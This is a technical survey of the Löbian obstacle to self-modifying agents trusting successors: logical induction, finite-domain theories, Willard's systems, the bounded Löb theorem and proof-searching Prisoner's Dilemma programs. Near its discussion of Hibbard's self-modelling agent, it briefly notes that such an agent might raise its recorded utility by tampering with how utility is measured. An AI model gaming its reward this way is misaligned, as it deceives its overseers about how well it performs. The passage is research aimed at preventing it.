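This is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It requires only the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as long as they cannot express δ, but the same restriction would also protect S5, the logic they are meant to replace, from the paradox.

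### Waiting with 90% confidence

The 2013 system avoids Löb's theorem, but it is subject to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent forever puts off pressing a button. Suppose one agent acts at each step. Let Bₙ be the statement "the button gets pressed at step n or later". The agent at step n waits if P(Bₙ₊₁) is at least 0.9 and presses the button otherwise.

1. Suppose P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.9 for some n.
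2. A press at step n + 2 or later is also a press at step n + 1 or later, so P(Bₙ₊₂) is below 0.9 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(Bₙ₊₂) is below 0.9. It is therefore certain that the agent at step n + 1 presses.
4. The system is then certain of Bₙ₊₁, which contradicts the first step.

So P(Bₙ₊₁) is at least 0.9 for every n, and every agent waits. Nobody ever presses the button, even though the system always assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to somebody pressing it. With a threshold of 99.9%, the agents would still wait, and the system would assign the same false claim a probability of at least 0.999.

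*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* describes a further limit, found during an attempt to break a proof of this kind. The system obeys the reflection principle in every particular case, but it cannot assign any positive probability to the general statement that its probabilities are coherent and obey such a principle. An agent would want to rely on that statement when judging a successor of the same design.

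### A market in mathematical statements

A computable system has to give up some of the laws of probability, at least for a while. By one of these laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so an agent that obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to explain why an agent with limited time needs a different standard.

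Their standard treats probabilities as prices. On day n, a share in a statement φ costs Pₙ(φ) dollars, and it is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. The time it takes to work out its strategy must grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

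A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems published so far. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader within the limit on computing time exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the exact limit is not crucial.

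Suppose φₙ states that the van's route planner finishes its work on map n. Each φₙ is provable, but the proofs take years to appear. One trader buys a share in φₙ whenever it costs less than 95 cents, but never holds more than one unproved share at a time. Every share it buys eventually pays $1, so it gains at least 5 cents on each. If it could do this infinitely often, it would exploit the market, so from some day on, φₙ must cost at least 95 cents on day n, long before its proof arrives.

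Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. The program lists all the quick traders, limits their budgets and combines them into one large trader. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader only buys shares that cost $1 and only sells shares that cost nothing, so that it cannot profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. The program finds a close approximation by brute force, so the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or $1 in total.

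For a daily version of the 30% sentence, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents", the market's price approaches 30 cents, so closely that no quick trader can tell which side it will fall on. The market's prices also come to reflect a limited trust in PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1. But the price of the unrestricted statement that PA is consistent converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because the theorem prover for PA can never prove or disprove it.

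### Trust in later prices

The *self-trust theorem* of Garrabrant and colleagues compares today's prices with those on a chosen later day. Roughly, it states

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero over time. If the market supposes that it will later give "this route arrives by six" a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already gives the statement at least about 95%. This holds even if it now considers the route a poor one. It is a probabilistic counterpart of the soundness schema, and it covers later judgements that the market cannot yet predict.

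The market needs an exception for sentences such as "the later price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the market should not defer to that price. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 just above p. The market then trusts its later prices in general but still accounts for the errors that paradoxical sentences will cause in them.

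A companion theorem gives an agent a reason to leave decisions to its later self. It shows that an option's expected value today matches the market's current expectation of the option's later estimate, even when the comparison covers only the cases where the later self would choose that option. Suppose route A is worth 0.6 and route B 0.5 by today's prices, and a night of further calculation is expected to leave A at 0.6 and move B to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. An agent that chooses today takes A, for 0.6. If it waits until tomorrow, it takes B at 0.8 half the time and A at 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. As long as waiting does no harm, leaving the choice until later never looks worse, because the later self can still take A.

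The parent in the suggester and verifier design could not give its successor this sort of approval. But a logical inductor's "successor" is the same market after more calculation. The theorem does not cover a rewrite that reasons differently, or routes whose value depends on how the agent chooses. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to everything but has no method for deciding what to do, or even which questions to work on. Demski and colleagues' *Understanding Trust* covers agents that do choose, but its results are only sketched.

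The guarantees also hold only in the long run. If you replace the prices on the first million days with any others, you still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a million bad days. So the theory doesn't rule out a disastrous price on the day the van considers a particular rewrite. Garrabrant and colleagues add that there is no computable bound on how long the prices take to become good, and they call the running time "abysmal". They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal that no computer can run but that has helped people understand practical methods.

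Even in the long run, an agent that relies on these prices can procrastinate. Suppose it presses the button on day n only if the price of "somebody presses after day n" is below 90 cents. If it pressed on infinitely many days, each of those statements could be proved by calculating up to the next press. Their prices would then approach $1, and the agent would stop pressing. So from some day on it always waits, while the price of a future press stays at 90 cents or more. No proof ever brings the price down, because no finite calculation can show that nobody will press again.

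### Arguments that later arguments can overturn

A logical inductor comes to trust a way of reasoning after it has predicted well. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a program that could judge an argument by its content, as a proof checker does, but without requiring certainty.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. With no known connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", one can provisionally treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities. This predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in all. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but noticing that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even overturns that estimate completely. For twin primes, the known corrections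 raise the estimate by only about 30%.

A *heuristic estimator* would take a statement and a set of such arguments and return a best guess, which further arguments could change. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it might trust itself in this sense. If it sees an argument showing that a good argument for φ exists, it could count this as a reason to believe φ, even without seeing the good argument itself.

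Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, because the estimator never has to accept the statement "if a good argument for φ exists, then φ". It treats the existence of such an argument as evidence for φ, which other evidence may outweigh. A proof-based agent cannot accept φ provisionally and retract it later.

With this rule, an estimator that accepts the axioms of ZFC might conclude that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can prove that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it can also prove that it has all these proofs. The estimator would take this as strong evidence that each finite set is consistent, and then combine the cases. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so the estimator would conclude that ZFC is almost surely consistent. In Weaver's example, a theory that relied on proof alone could not take this last step.

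Christiano and colleagues call this part of their paper speculative and advise most readers to skip it. They list six properties a good estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments. They know of no estimator that has all six. Their best attempt, which tracks selected correlations between the steps of a calculation, sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a squared number.

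Valid arguments can mislead an estimator, which would be a further difficulty for a self-modifying agent. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with no reason to expect either value more, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the guess worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. The conclusion of a valid proof from true axioms is true no matter who chose the proof, but an estimator given arguments by an untrusted source would also have to consider which arguments that source left out.

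## Whether a finite universe removes the problem

The remedies described so far, logical and probabilistic, accept that Löb's theorem applies to an agent judging its successor. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that it need not apply. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern theories about infinitely many numbers, but an agent in our universe deals with only finitely many things. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard therefore proposes that agents reason in a theory with a finite domain. The book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives a longer version of the argument.

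### A theory without infinity

The argument starts from physicist Seth Lloyd's 2002 calculation that the observable universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so it will stay below 10¹²⁴ bits for the next trillion years. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so the universe has at most N = 2^(10¹²⁴) possible states during that time.

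An agent in such a universe can distinguish at most N observations and choose among at most N actions. A history of t steps consists of t actions and t observations, so there are at most N²ᵗ such histories. The number of policies, which assign an action to every history, is also finite, as is the number of programs that fit into the universe's memory. Hibbard also limits probabilities and utilities to N different values, because nothing in the universe could represent more. These numbers are enormous, but the argument only requires them to be finite.

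In a finite domain with elements d₁ to dₘ, "there is" and "for every" are abbreviations for long statements without quantifiers:

∃x φ(x) ↔ φ(d₁) ∨ φ(d₂) ∨ … ∨ φ(dₘ)

∀x φ(x) ↔ φ(d₁) ∧ φ(d₂) ∧ … ∧ φ(dₘ)

Replacing every quantifier in this way is called *quantifier elimination*. Hibbard's example is an arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which wraps around after 2, so that 2 + 1 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 1. Two tables with nine entries each define addition and multiplication completely. Suppose we want to know whether every number in this arithmetic has a square root:

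∀x ∃y (y × y = x)

1. Expand "for every x" into three parts: ∃y (y × y = 0) ∧ ∃y (y × y = 1) ∧ ∃y (y × y = 2).
2. Expand each "there is a y". The last part, for instance, becomes 0 × 0 = 2 ∨ 1 × 1 = 2 ∨ 2 × 2 = 2.
3. Look up the products. The squares of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1.
4. The first two parts are true and the third is false, so the whole statement is false and its negation is true.

The same procedure settles every statement about this arithmetic, or about any other finite domain whose tables are known. The theory is therefore decidable and complete. It is also consistent, because no statement can be both true and false.

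Gödel's second theorem concerns the statement ¬□⊥, which covers the code numbers of all proofs. A theory with only N numbers has codes for at most N proofs, so it cannot express its own consistency in Gödel's form, or the provability conditions for all statements. Hibbard looked for a counterpart of Gödel's theorems for finite domains and found none. The book concludes that an agent can use such a theory to prove that its actions, including building a successor, achieve its goals without meeting the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still study PA if someone asks it to, but it doesn't need PA to decide what to do.

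### The size of the expanded formula

The procedure requires a reasoner with enough memory to carry it out. Suppose a parent wants to prove something about every state of a successor's memory. If that memory holds 400 bits, enough for 50 letters of text, it has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ states. Expanding a single "for every state" produces more clauses than the universe has bits. A statement with two quantifiers, such as "from every state the program can reach a safe state", produces as many clauses when the memory holds only 200 bits. A memory of one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

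An agent could save space by checking the clauses one at a time instead of writing them all down. But even at one check every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, roughly the shortest time physicists consider meaningful, checking all the clauses for the 400-bit memory would take about 10⁷⁰ years.

Hibbard concedes that the expanded statements may be too long to work with and suggests looking for short cuts. Some statements have them, but Stockmeyer and Meyer's *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity* (2002) shows that others don't, using a decidable theory about whole numbers and finite sets of them. The paper measures difficulty by the number of gates a circuit needs, where each gate combines two bits. This count includes the hardware for any stored table of answers, which could otherwise make every finite problem look easy. A circuit that decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols needs more than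 10¹²⁵ gates, too many to fit into the known universe even if each were the size of a proton.

That theory has infinitely many numbers, but a similar result holds when every quantifier has a finite range. In 1967 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht studied arithmetic in which each quantifier runs only up to a stated number, which may be written with exponents, such as 3^(2⁵). Every sentence is then decidable by checking cases. Ehrenfeucht showed that the circuits needed to decide these sentences nonetheless grow exponentially with sentence length. Stockmeyer and Meyer describe the argument:

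1. There are so many yes-or-no functions of n bits that some of them need circuits of exponential size.
2. Put these functions in dictionary order, and let f be the first of those that are hardest to compute.
3. That description of f is short. A sentence whose length grows only in proportion to n can state that f answers "yes" to a particular input.
4. A circuit that decides all sentences of that length can therefore be used to compute f, so it must be exponentially large itself.

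Stockmeyer and Meyer compare this to the Berry paradox, which concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". That phrase seems to name the integer in eighteen syllables. Gödel's proof has a similar relation to the liar paradox, "this statement is false". Bounding the quantifiers removes undecidability, but the same kind of self-reference then shows that some questions take too much computation to answer. The result is about the hardest sentences of each length, so it rules out a method that needs little computation for every rewrite, though a particular rewrite may still have a proof that needs little.

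### Where infinity comes back in

Real programs don't store arithmetic as tables. A table for adding two 64-bit numbers would need 2¹²⁸ entries (about 3 × 10³⁸), whereas two of PA's axioms define addition for all natural numbers. Hibbard accepts that an agent's theory would have to define its functions by equations and procedures, as shorthand for tables too large to write out.

Using equations as shorthand for a table weakens the guarantee of consistency. A table can't give two answers for 2 + 2 because it has only one entry for it, but a set of equations can. If a designer's equations for the three-number arithmetic imply both 2 + 2 = 1 and 2 + 2 = 0, they also imply 1 = 0, and from that an agent can prove anything. Hibbard replies that checking such equations is ordinary software verification and has nothing to do with Gödel. This is true of the designer's task, but the parent agent has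 to prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable while relying on the same equations.

The agent of Fallenstein and Soares, with its suggester and verifier, shows why a finite set of choices is not enough to avoid the obstacle. It makes one observation from a finite set and takes one action from a finite set. Suppose each set has two members. "For every observation and action" then expands into four statements of this form:

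□φ(o, a) → φ(o, a)

where φ(o, a) states that action a is at least as good as the fallback after observation o. No quantifier over observations or actions remains, but □ still means "there is a proof", and the proof can have any length. Suppose one of the four φ's is false and the agent's theory T can refute it by a short calculation. To prove that φ would be true if it were provable, T would then have to prove that φ has no proof. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof amounts to proving T consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T can't do that. The obstacle therefore arises with only two observations and two actions.

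Hibbard could answer that the successor has a finite memory and can find only finitely many proofs. The parent then needs to show only that no proof that fits in that memory leads to a false conclusion. Because this statement is about a finite domain, quantifier elimination would confirm it if it is true and the domain is large enough to code those proofs. But even one kilobyte of proof storage allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ candidates, which is too many to check. The parent needs a short general argument instead, and a finite universe doesn't provide one. Limiting proof length doesn't avoid Löb's theorem either, since Critch proves a version of it for reasoners with limited resources.

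Hibbard also points out that an agent can prove a statement without holding the whole proof in memory, by working through it in pieces and discarding the earlier ones. The agent can therefore prove some statements whose proofs are too large to have code numbers in the finite domain. Hibbard counts this as another barrier to restating Gödel's theorems for finite theories. It is also a problem for the parent, because a successor that works this way may act on proofs that the parent's theory cannot describe.

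The argument shows that, given a true and complete description of a finite world, some finite calculation would answer any question about a successor. If a good rewrite has no usable proof, the cause is a lack of time, memory or knowledge. Hibbard also notes that an agent with finite memory can prove only finitely many statements, so its knowledge would be incomplete even if Gödel had never proved anything. Hibbard considers inaccurate models of the world and limits on memory and speed to be more serious problems than the logical ones. That may well be right, but the Löbian obstacle arises because of such limits, since an agent able to calculate everything its successor will do has no need to trust the successor's proofs.

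### Theories that escape Gödel's conditions

A theory can also avoid Gödel's conclusions while keeping infinitely many numbers, if it is weakened in some other way. Presburger arithmetic has addition but no multiplication of one variable by another, so it can't encode the running of arbitrary programs. It can still express 3 × x as x + x + x. Because there are infinitely many numbers, its quantifier elimination can't list all the cases, and instead replaces a statement with an equivalent condition that has no quantifier. For example, "there is a whole number y with a < y and y < b" becomes a + 1 < b. A delivery program could use this to find out whether there is a free time slot between two appointments.

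Presburger arithmetic is complete, but some of its theorems have only very long proofs. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, showed that for every decision procedure and every sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps to decide, where c is a fixed positive constant. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs, for any complete set of easily recognised axioms. Even a brilliant suggester therefore can't get these theorems through a proof gate, because their proofs are too long to write down.

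Dan Willard's self-verifying systems give up something else. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a system "self-justifying" if it proves its own consistency and is consistent. A system can easily prove its own consistency by taking it as an axiom, but adding that axiom makes most systems inconsistent.

Willard avoids this by limiting how numbers can grow. The systems use subtraction, division and five other operations that never produce a result larger than their largest input. They express addition only through subtraction. The law x + y = y + x, for example, becomes "if z is at least x and z − x = y, then z − y = x". This applies only to a sum z that already exists and doesn't assert that every two numbers have a sum. Roughly, the restriction interferes with Gödel's proof because joining two proofs gives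 a longer proof with a larger code number, which the system can't always prove exists.

Two kinds of system result:

- One proves that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. It can prove its own consistency for restricted kinds of proof that don't use lemmas, meaning intermediate results that a proof establishes once and then reuses.
- The other doesn't even prove that every number has a successor, the number one larger. It can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

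Both still prove PA's theorems of the form "this never happens", once those theorems are restated in terms of subtraction and division. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) reduces some of these systems from infinitely many axioms to finitely many.

There is little room to strengthen these systems. Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent system can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it also proves that sums and products always exist. Robert Solovay extended this to systems that prove only that every number has a successor, provided they keep PA's "never" theorems about subtraction and division. Willard calls the systems awkward "in some serious respects". An agent that gave up successors could not prove that every time step has a next one.

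Even with that concession, the agent doesn't get what a parent needs. Willard proves a version of Löb's theorem for these systems: if such a system is consistent and keeps PA's "never" theorems, it can't prove the soundness schema for all statements of that form. In Fallenstein and Christiano's chain of theories, proving the next theory consistent was enough to trust its proof that the van never enters the river. That step fails in Willard's systems, so an agent could know that its theory is consistent and still be unable to rely on such proofs in general.

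Willard's substitute is a limited form of trust. If the system proves that the van never enters the river, it can infer that the van stays out of the river up to time x, as long as x is not too close to the largest number the system can show to exist. In the version without successors, a number greater than x + 1 must exist. The loss resembles the single step that an agent gives up in the κ method.

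Willard's system can prove the full schema for statements that something exists or happens at some time. "The button gets pressed at some time" is one such statement. Fallenstein and Christiano's chain avoided procrastination by not trusting proofs of that statement, so a designer would have to check separately that an agent using Willard's system doesn't put off its task forever.

### The self-modelling agent

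Hibbard's own design doesn't require proofs. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proofs about the physical world offer less certainty than they seem to, because they depend on assumed probabilities. Even an agent that only counts how often one event followed another has to assume that nothing has corrupted its memory.

The usual model of a rational agent computes the value of an action by looking ahead at all possible futures. An agent with enough resources to do this exactly has nothing to gain from rewriting itself. Hibbard proves that such an agent never changes its policy, provided that it would do so only for a strict improvement and that the environment can't tamper with the agent. Self-improvement matters to agents that have to approximate, but they can't evaluate it by looking ahead, because an agent with a small computer can't work out in time what it would decide with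 a large one.

The *self-modelling agent* looks back instead. It keeps a history hₜ of its actions a₁, …, aₜ and observations o₁, …, oₜ. A function u gives each history a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. In the simplest version, from Hibbard's conference paper, the agent first calculates how well things went after each past action aᵢ:

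ov(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γu(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱu(hₜ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

The agent rounds the result to one of finitely many values. The division makes short and long records comparable by scaling each sum to what it would be if the record continued forever at the same weighted average utility. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the van's program adds memory at step i. Utility is 0.4 during that step and 0.8 in each of the next two. The sum is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, and dividing by 7/8 gives about 1.14. A constant utility of 0.4 would give 0.8.

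The agent then adds these values to its record as if they were observations, producing an expanded history h′ₜ. It looks for the program q that best explains the expanded history:

q = the program that maximises P(h′ₜ | q) × 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h′ₜ | q) is the probability that q would produce the recorded observations and values in response to the agent's actions, and |q| is the length of q in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's score, so the agent prefers short explanations. It uses q to predict the value of each possible next action a:

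v(a) = the sum, over all possible values r, of r × P(ov = r | h′ₜ, a)

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest v(a). If more memory has usually led to higher utility, q can capture that pattern, and the agent will add memory when it expects this to increase utility. The agent does not need to prove anything about its successor's reasoning or assume that the successor will have a particular form.

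A search for q always ends, because a program that lists the whole record explains it perfectly. No program longer than that one can score higher, which leaves only finitely many to check. But the search takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the record, so a real agent would have to approximate this too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests deep learning, the technique DeepMind used for a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of moves.

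Hibbard compares the method to predicting the strength of chess programs. Diogo Ferreira found in 2013 that a chess program's rating depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches. One can therefore use the ratings at several depths to estimate the strength of a deeper-searching version before building it. The self-modelling agent is supposed to learn a similar relation between its computing resources and its future utility.

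The analogy also shows the method's main weakness. Search depth is a single quantity, so ratings at tested depths can help predict how a slightly deeper search will perform. They provide very little information about replacing the way the program evaluates positions, which is a different kind of change. Similarly, a self-modelling agent has no good basis for judging a rewrite unlike any in its record. The record also omits the worst rewrites, because an agent that destroys itself can't record the result.

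The value of ov can be misleading for a recent rewrite, even one of a familiar kind. One step after the rewrite, the formula for ov contains only one utility, and dividing it by 1 − γ amounts to assuming that it will last forever. A rewrite that speeds up the van today but damages its gate next month therefore looks excellent until the damage appears.

Hibbard's remedy is a training stage in which the designers force various improvements and kinds of damage on the agent, so that it learns their effects before it is free to choose. This adds to the record only changes that the designers thought of and were willing to try. The agent might also learn to raise its recorded utility by interfering with how it is measured. Hibbard adapts the design to prevent this in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*.

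The version in the book also limits what the agent can rewrite. None of its available actions directly change its core program, though it may acquire more computing power and make the program more efficient after checking that a change is correct. In a finite world, an agent with unlimited computing power could determine whether any such change is correct. With limited resources, the agent may be unable to find a proof, so Hibbard has it test the new code on a sample of inputs and accept a preset probability of error.

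## Löb's theorem when proofs have a length limit

A parent agent cannot check every string that its successor might store, but a theory can rule out every short proof of a contradiction with an argument much shorter than a list of those strings. A real agent only reads proofs up to some length, so its parent only has to trust proofs up to that length. Löb's theorem allows this, but it forbids a single argument that works for every length.

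### Consistency up to n symbols

Let □ₙφ mean "φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols". The *bounded consistency statement* for n is

Con(n): T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols.

In symbols, Con(n) is ¬□ₙ⊥, and the ordinary consistency statement ¬□⊥ is equivalent to "Con(n) for every n". Con(n) is short even when n is large, because writing n in binary takes about log₂ n symbols (30 for a billion).

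If T is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each particular n by checking that none of the finitely many strings of at most n symbols is a proof of a contradiction. The length of this proof grows exponentially with n, because even a two-symbol alphabet has 2ⁿ strings of length n.

Much shorter proofs exist. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), the logician Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that T's shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on T, and asked whether some fixed power of n is also enough. Pudlák proved in 1986 that it is, for a wide class of theories that includes PA. He later found tighter bounds for proofs that may name an object once they have shown that it exists. Ignoring constant factors, the shortest such proof has at least n/(log n)² symbols. If T also has finitely many axioms and can encode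 finite sequences, the shortest such proof has at most a constant multiple of n symbols.

Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cites the lower bound when discussing whether anyone could show that PA has no contradiction shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. By that bound, a PA proof of this would need roughly 2⁹⁸⁰ symbols, too many for anyone to write down. For smaller limits, the required length depends on constants that are mostly unknown. Friedman's later note, *Goedel's Second*, calls the state of knowledge about "hard numbers" for systems close to mathematical practice "rather unclear".

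The lower bound comes from a bounded version of Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be a statement that T proves equivalent to "δ(n) has no proof of at most n symbols".

1. If δ(n) had such a proof, T could check it and would then also prove that δ(n) is false. So if T is consistent, every proof of δ(n) has more than n symbols.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself. This gives a short proof that Con(m) implies δ(n), for some m that is at most a fixed power of n.
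3. A very short proof of Con(m) would therefore give a proof of δ(n) with at most n symbols, which does not exist.

Pudlák proves the upper bound using a partial definition of truth. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth for its whole language, but it can define truth for statements of limited complexity, and a proof of at most n symbols contains only such statements. T can show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each rule of inference leads from true statements to true ones, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. The truth definition and the proof of Con(n) get longer as n grows, but only polynomially in n.

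### One proof for each limit or one for all

To rely on its successor's proofs, a parent needs bounded instances of the soundness schema:

□ₙφ → φ

For every φ and every particular n, whether a thousand or a billion, T proves that if φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols, then φ. If φ has such a proof, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, T can verify this by checking all strings of at most n symbols, so the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. Truth definitions again provide a much shorter proof than checking the strings does.

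Now take the single statement

∀n (□ₙφ → φ).

Every proof has finite length, so this is the same as □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves φ. In particular, T proves Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on, but not "Con(n) for every n".

This gap remains even though T can describe all the separate proofs. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) gives a procedure that writes out a proof of Con(n) for any given n in a number of steps polynomial in n. Even a weak theory of arithmetic proves that the procedure always succeeds. But T cannot derive "each Con(n) is true" from "each Con(n) has a proof", as in Weaver's example of the assistant.

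Proof lengths also show that T has no single proof of "Con(n) for every n". If it had one, it could prove any particular Con(n) by adding a line that fills in the number, and the total length would grow only like log n. But Friedman's lower bound on that length grows like n^ε, which is faster. Pudlák remarks that this is a roundabout way to derive Gödel's second theorem from its finite counterpart.

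### The bounded theorem

Critch proved his version of Löb's theorem in 2016 and published it in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. It concerns a family of statements p[k], one for each whole number k, and a function f that sets a length limit n = f(k) for each. Suppose a single proof in T covers all k above some k₁:

T ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□ₙp[k] → p[k]), where n = f(k).

Then there is a k₂ such that

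T ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p[k].

The function f must be computable, must never decrease, and must eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k. The limits k, √k and (log k)² all qualify, but 100 log k does not. This growth condition applies if the work T needs to check a proof is proportional to the proof's length. If checking takes more work, f must grow faster.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) state the condition as the length limit exceeding *some* multiple of log k, which is too weak. The statement p[k] contains the number k, so it has at least about log k symbols. If the limit is shorter than that, p[k] cannot have a proof within it, and the assumption holds trivially even if every p[k] is false.

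The proof follows that of the original theorem but keeps track of lengths. Choose a second limit m, also depending on k, that is much smaller than n but still grows faster than log k. The diagonal lemma supplies statements ψ[k] such that T proves

ψ[k] ↔ (□ₘψ[k] → p[k]).

1. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of at most m symbols. T can check that proof, and writing out the check gives a proof of □ₘψ[k].
2. Since ψ[k] states that □ₘψ[k] implies p[k], the two proofs together give a proof of p[k]. It is longer than m, but if m is small enough compared with n, it has at most n symbols.
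3. By assumption, p[k] is then true. So □ₘψ[k] implies p[k], which is what ψ[k] states.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are the same for every large k, so T has one proof of ψ[k] for all large k. Filling in a particular k makes it longer by only about a multiple of log k.
5. Because m grows faster than log k, this proof has at most m symbols once k is large enough. T can verify that too. So □ₘψ[k] holds, and with ψ[k] it gives p[k].

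Step 4 relies on a single proof that covers every k. If T needed a separate argument for each k, and those arguments grew like k², they would exceed the limit m and step 5 would fail. This is why T can prove Con(k) separately for each k without becoming inconsistent. If one proof covered every Con(k), the theorem with p[k] = ⊥ and n = k would give a proof of ⊥.

### Two programs that look for proofs about each other

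The theorem can also explain how a search succeeds when it seems bound to fail. Suppose two programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores −1. Defecting gives a program a higher score whatever the other does, but the programs can read each other's source code before choosing.

Critch, Dennis and Russell study a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all strings of at most k symbols for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its theory is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

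Most people expect two copies of DUPOC to defect. In several talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in total, audiences discussed the question in small groups for about five minutes, and around 95% then guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof.

The guess is natural if one follows the search step by step. A proof that traces the other program's run would have to include the moment when that program finds a proof, so it would be longer than that proof. But both copies are looking for a proof of the same statement, so the proof would have to be longer than itself.

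This rules out only proofs that trace the search. Let p[k] be the statement that two copies of DUPOC with limit k cooperate, and let n = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy will find one and cooperate. We can prove this from the code without running it, using the same short argument for every k. The bounded theorem then gives a proof of p[k] for all large k. The proof's length grows only like log k, so it fits within the limit, and both programs find it and cooperate.

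Löb's theorem can lead to defection as well as cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD defect when k is large. For both DUPOC and CUPOD, a proof of the prediction makes the prediction true. But a proof that driving into the river will deliver the parcels does not get them delivered, so the theorem that lets two copies of DUPOC cooperate is an obstacle for the van's parent program.

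Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, which the earlier paper had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and in their proof system it also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

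DUPOC's search is slow because it goes through strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. The result doesn't depend on the search order, though. Critch, Dennis and Russell note that if the search happened to begin with the right proof, both programs would cooperate within a fraction of a second. In an agent with a suggester and a verifier, the suggester would have to find that proof, and the length limit would apply to what the verifier reads.

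### How large the limit has to be

The bounded theorem establishes that a threshold k₂ exists but doesn't give its value. In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem for mathematicians: if T can prove □P → P in k symbols, how many symbols might it need to prove P? He asks for an upper bound that is a polynomial in k and the length of P, with explicit constants, for at least one standard theory. He also asks for an explicit limit above which two proof-searching programs are certain to cooperate. He suggests starting with a weak theory and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest limit that works.

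Such a bound depends on how long a proof a theory needs to verify one of its own proofs, as in step 1 above. Critch assumed that T can verify a proof of l symbols with a second proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of l. In their November paper, Duclaux and colleagues instead proved that, for PA with two extra symbols for the actions, the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial in l of degree 16. Agents built on language models wrote most of the computer-checked version in the proof language Lean, and this bound took up about 96,000 of its 159,000 lines.

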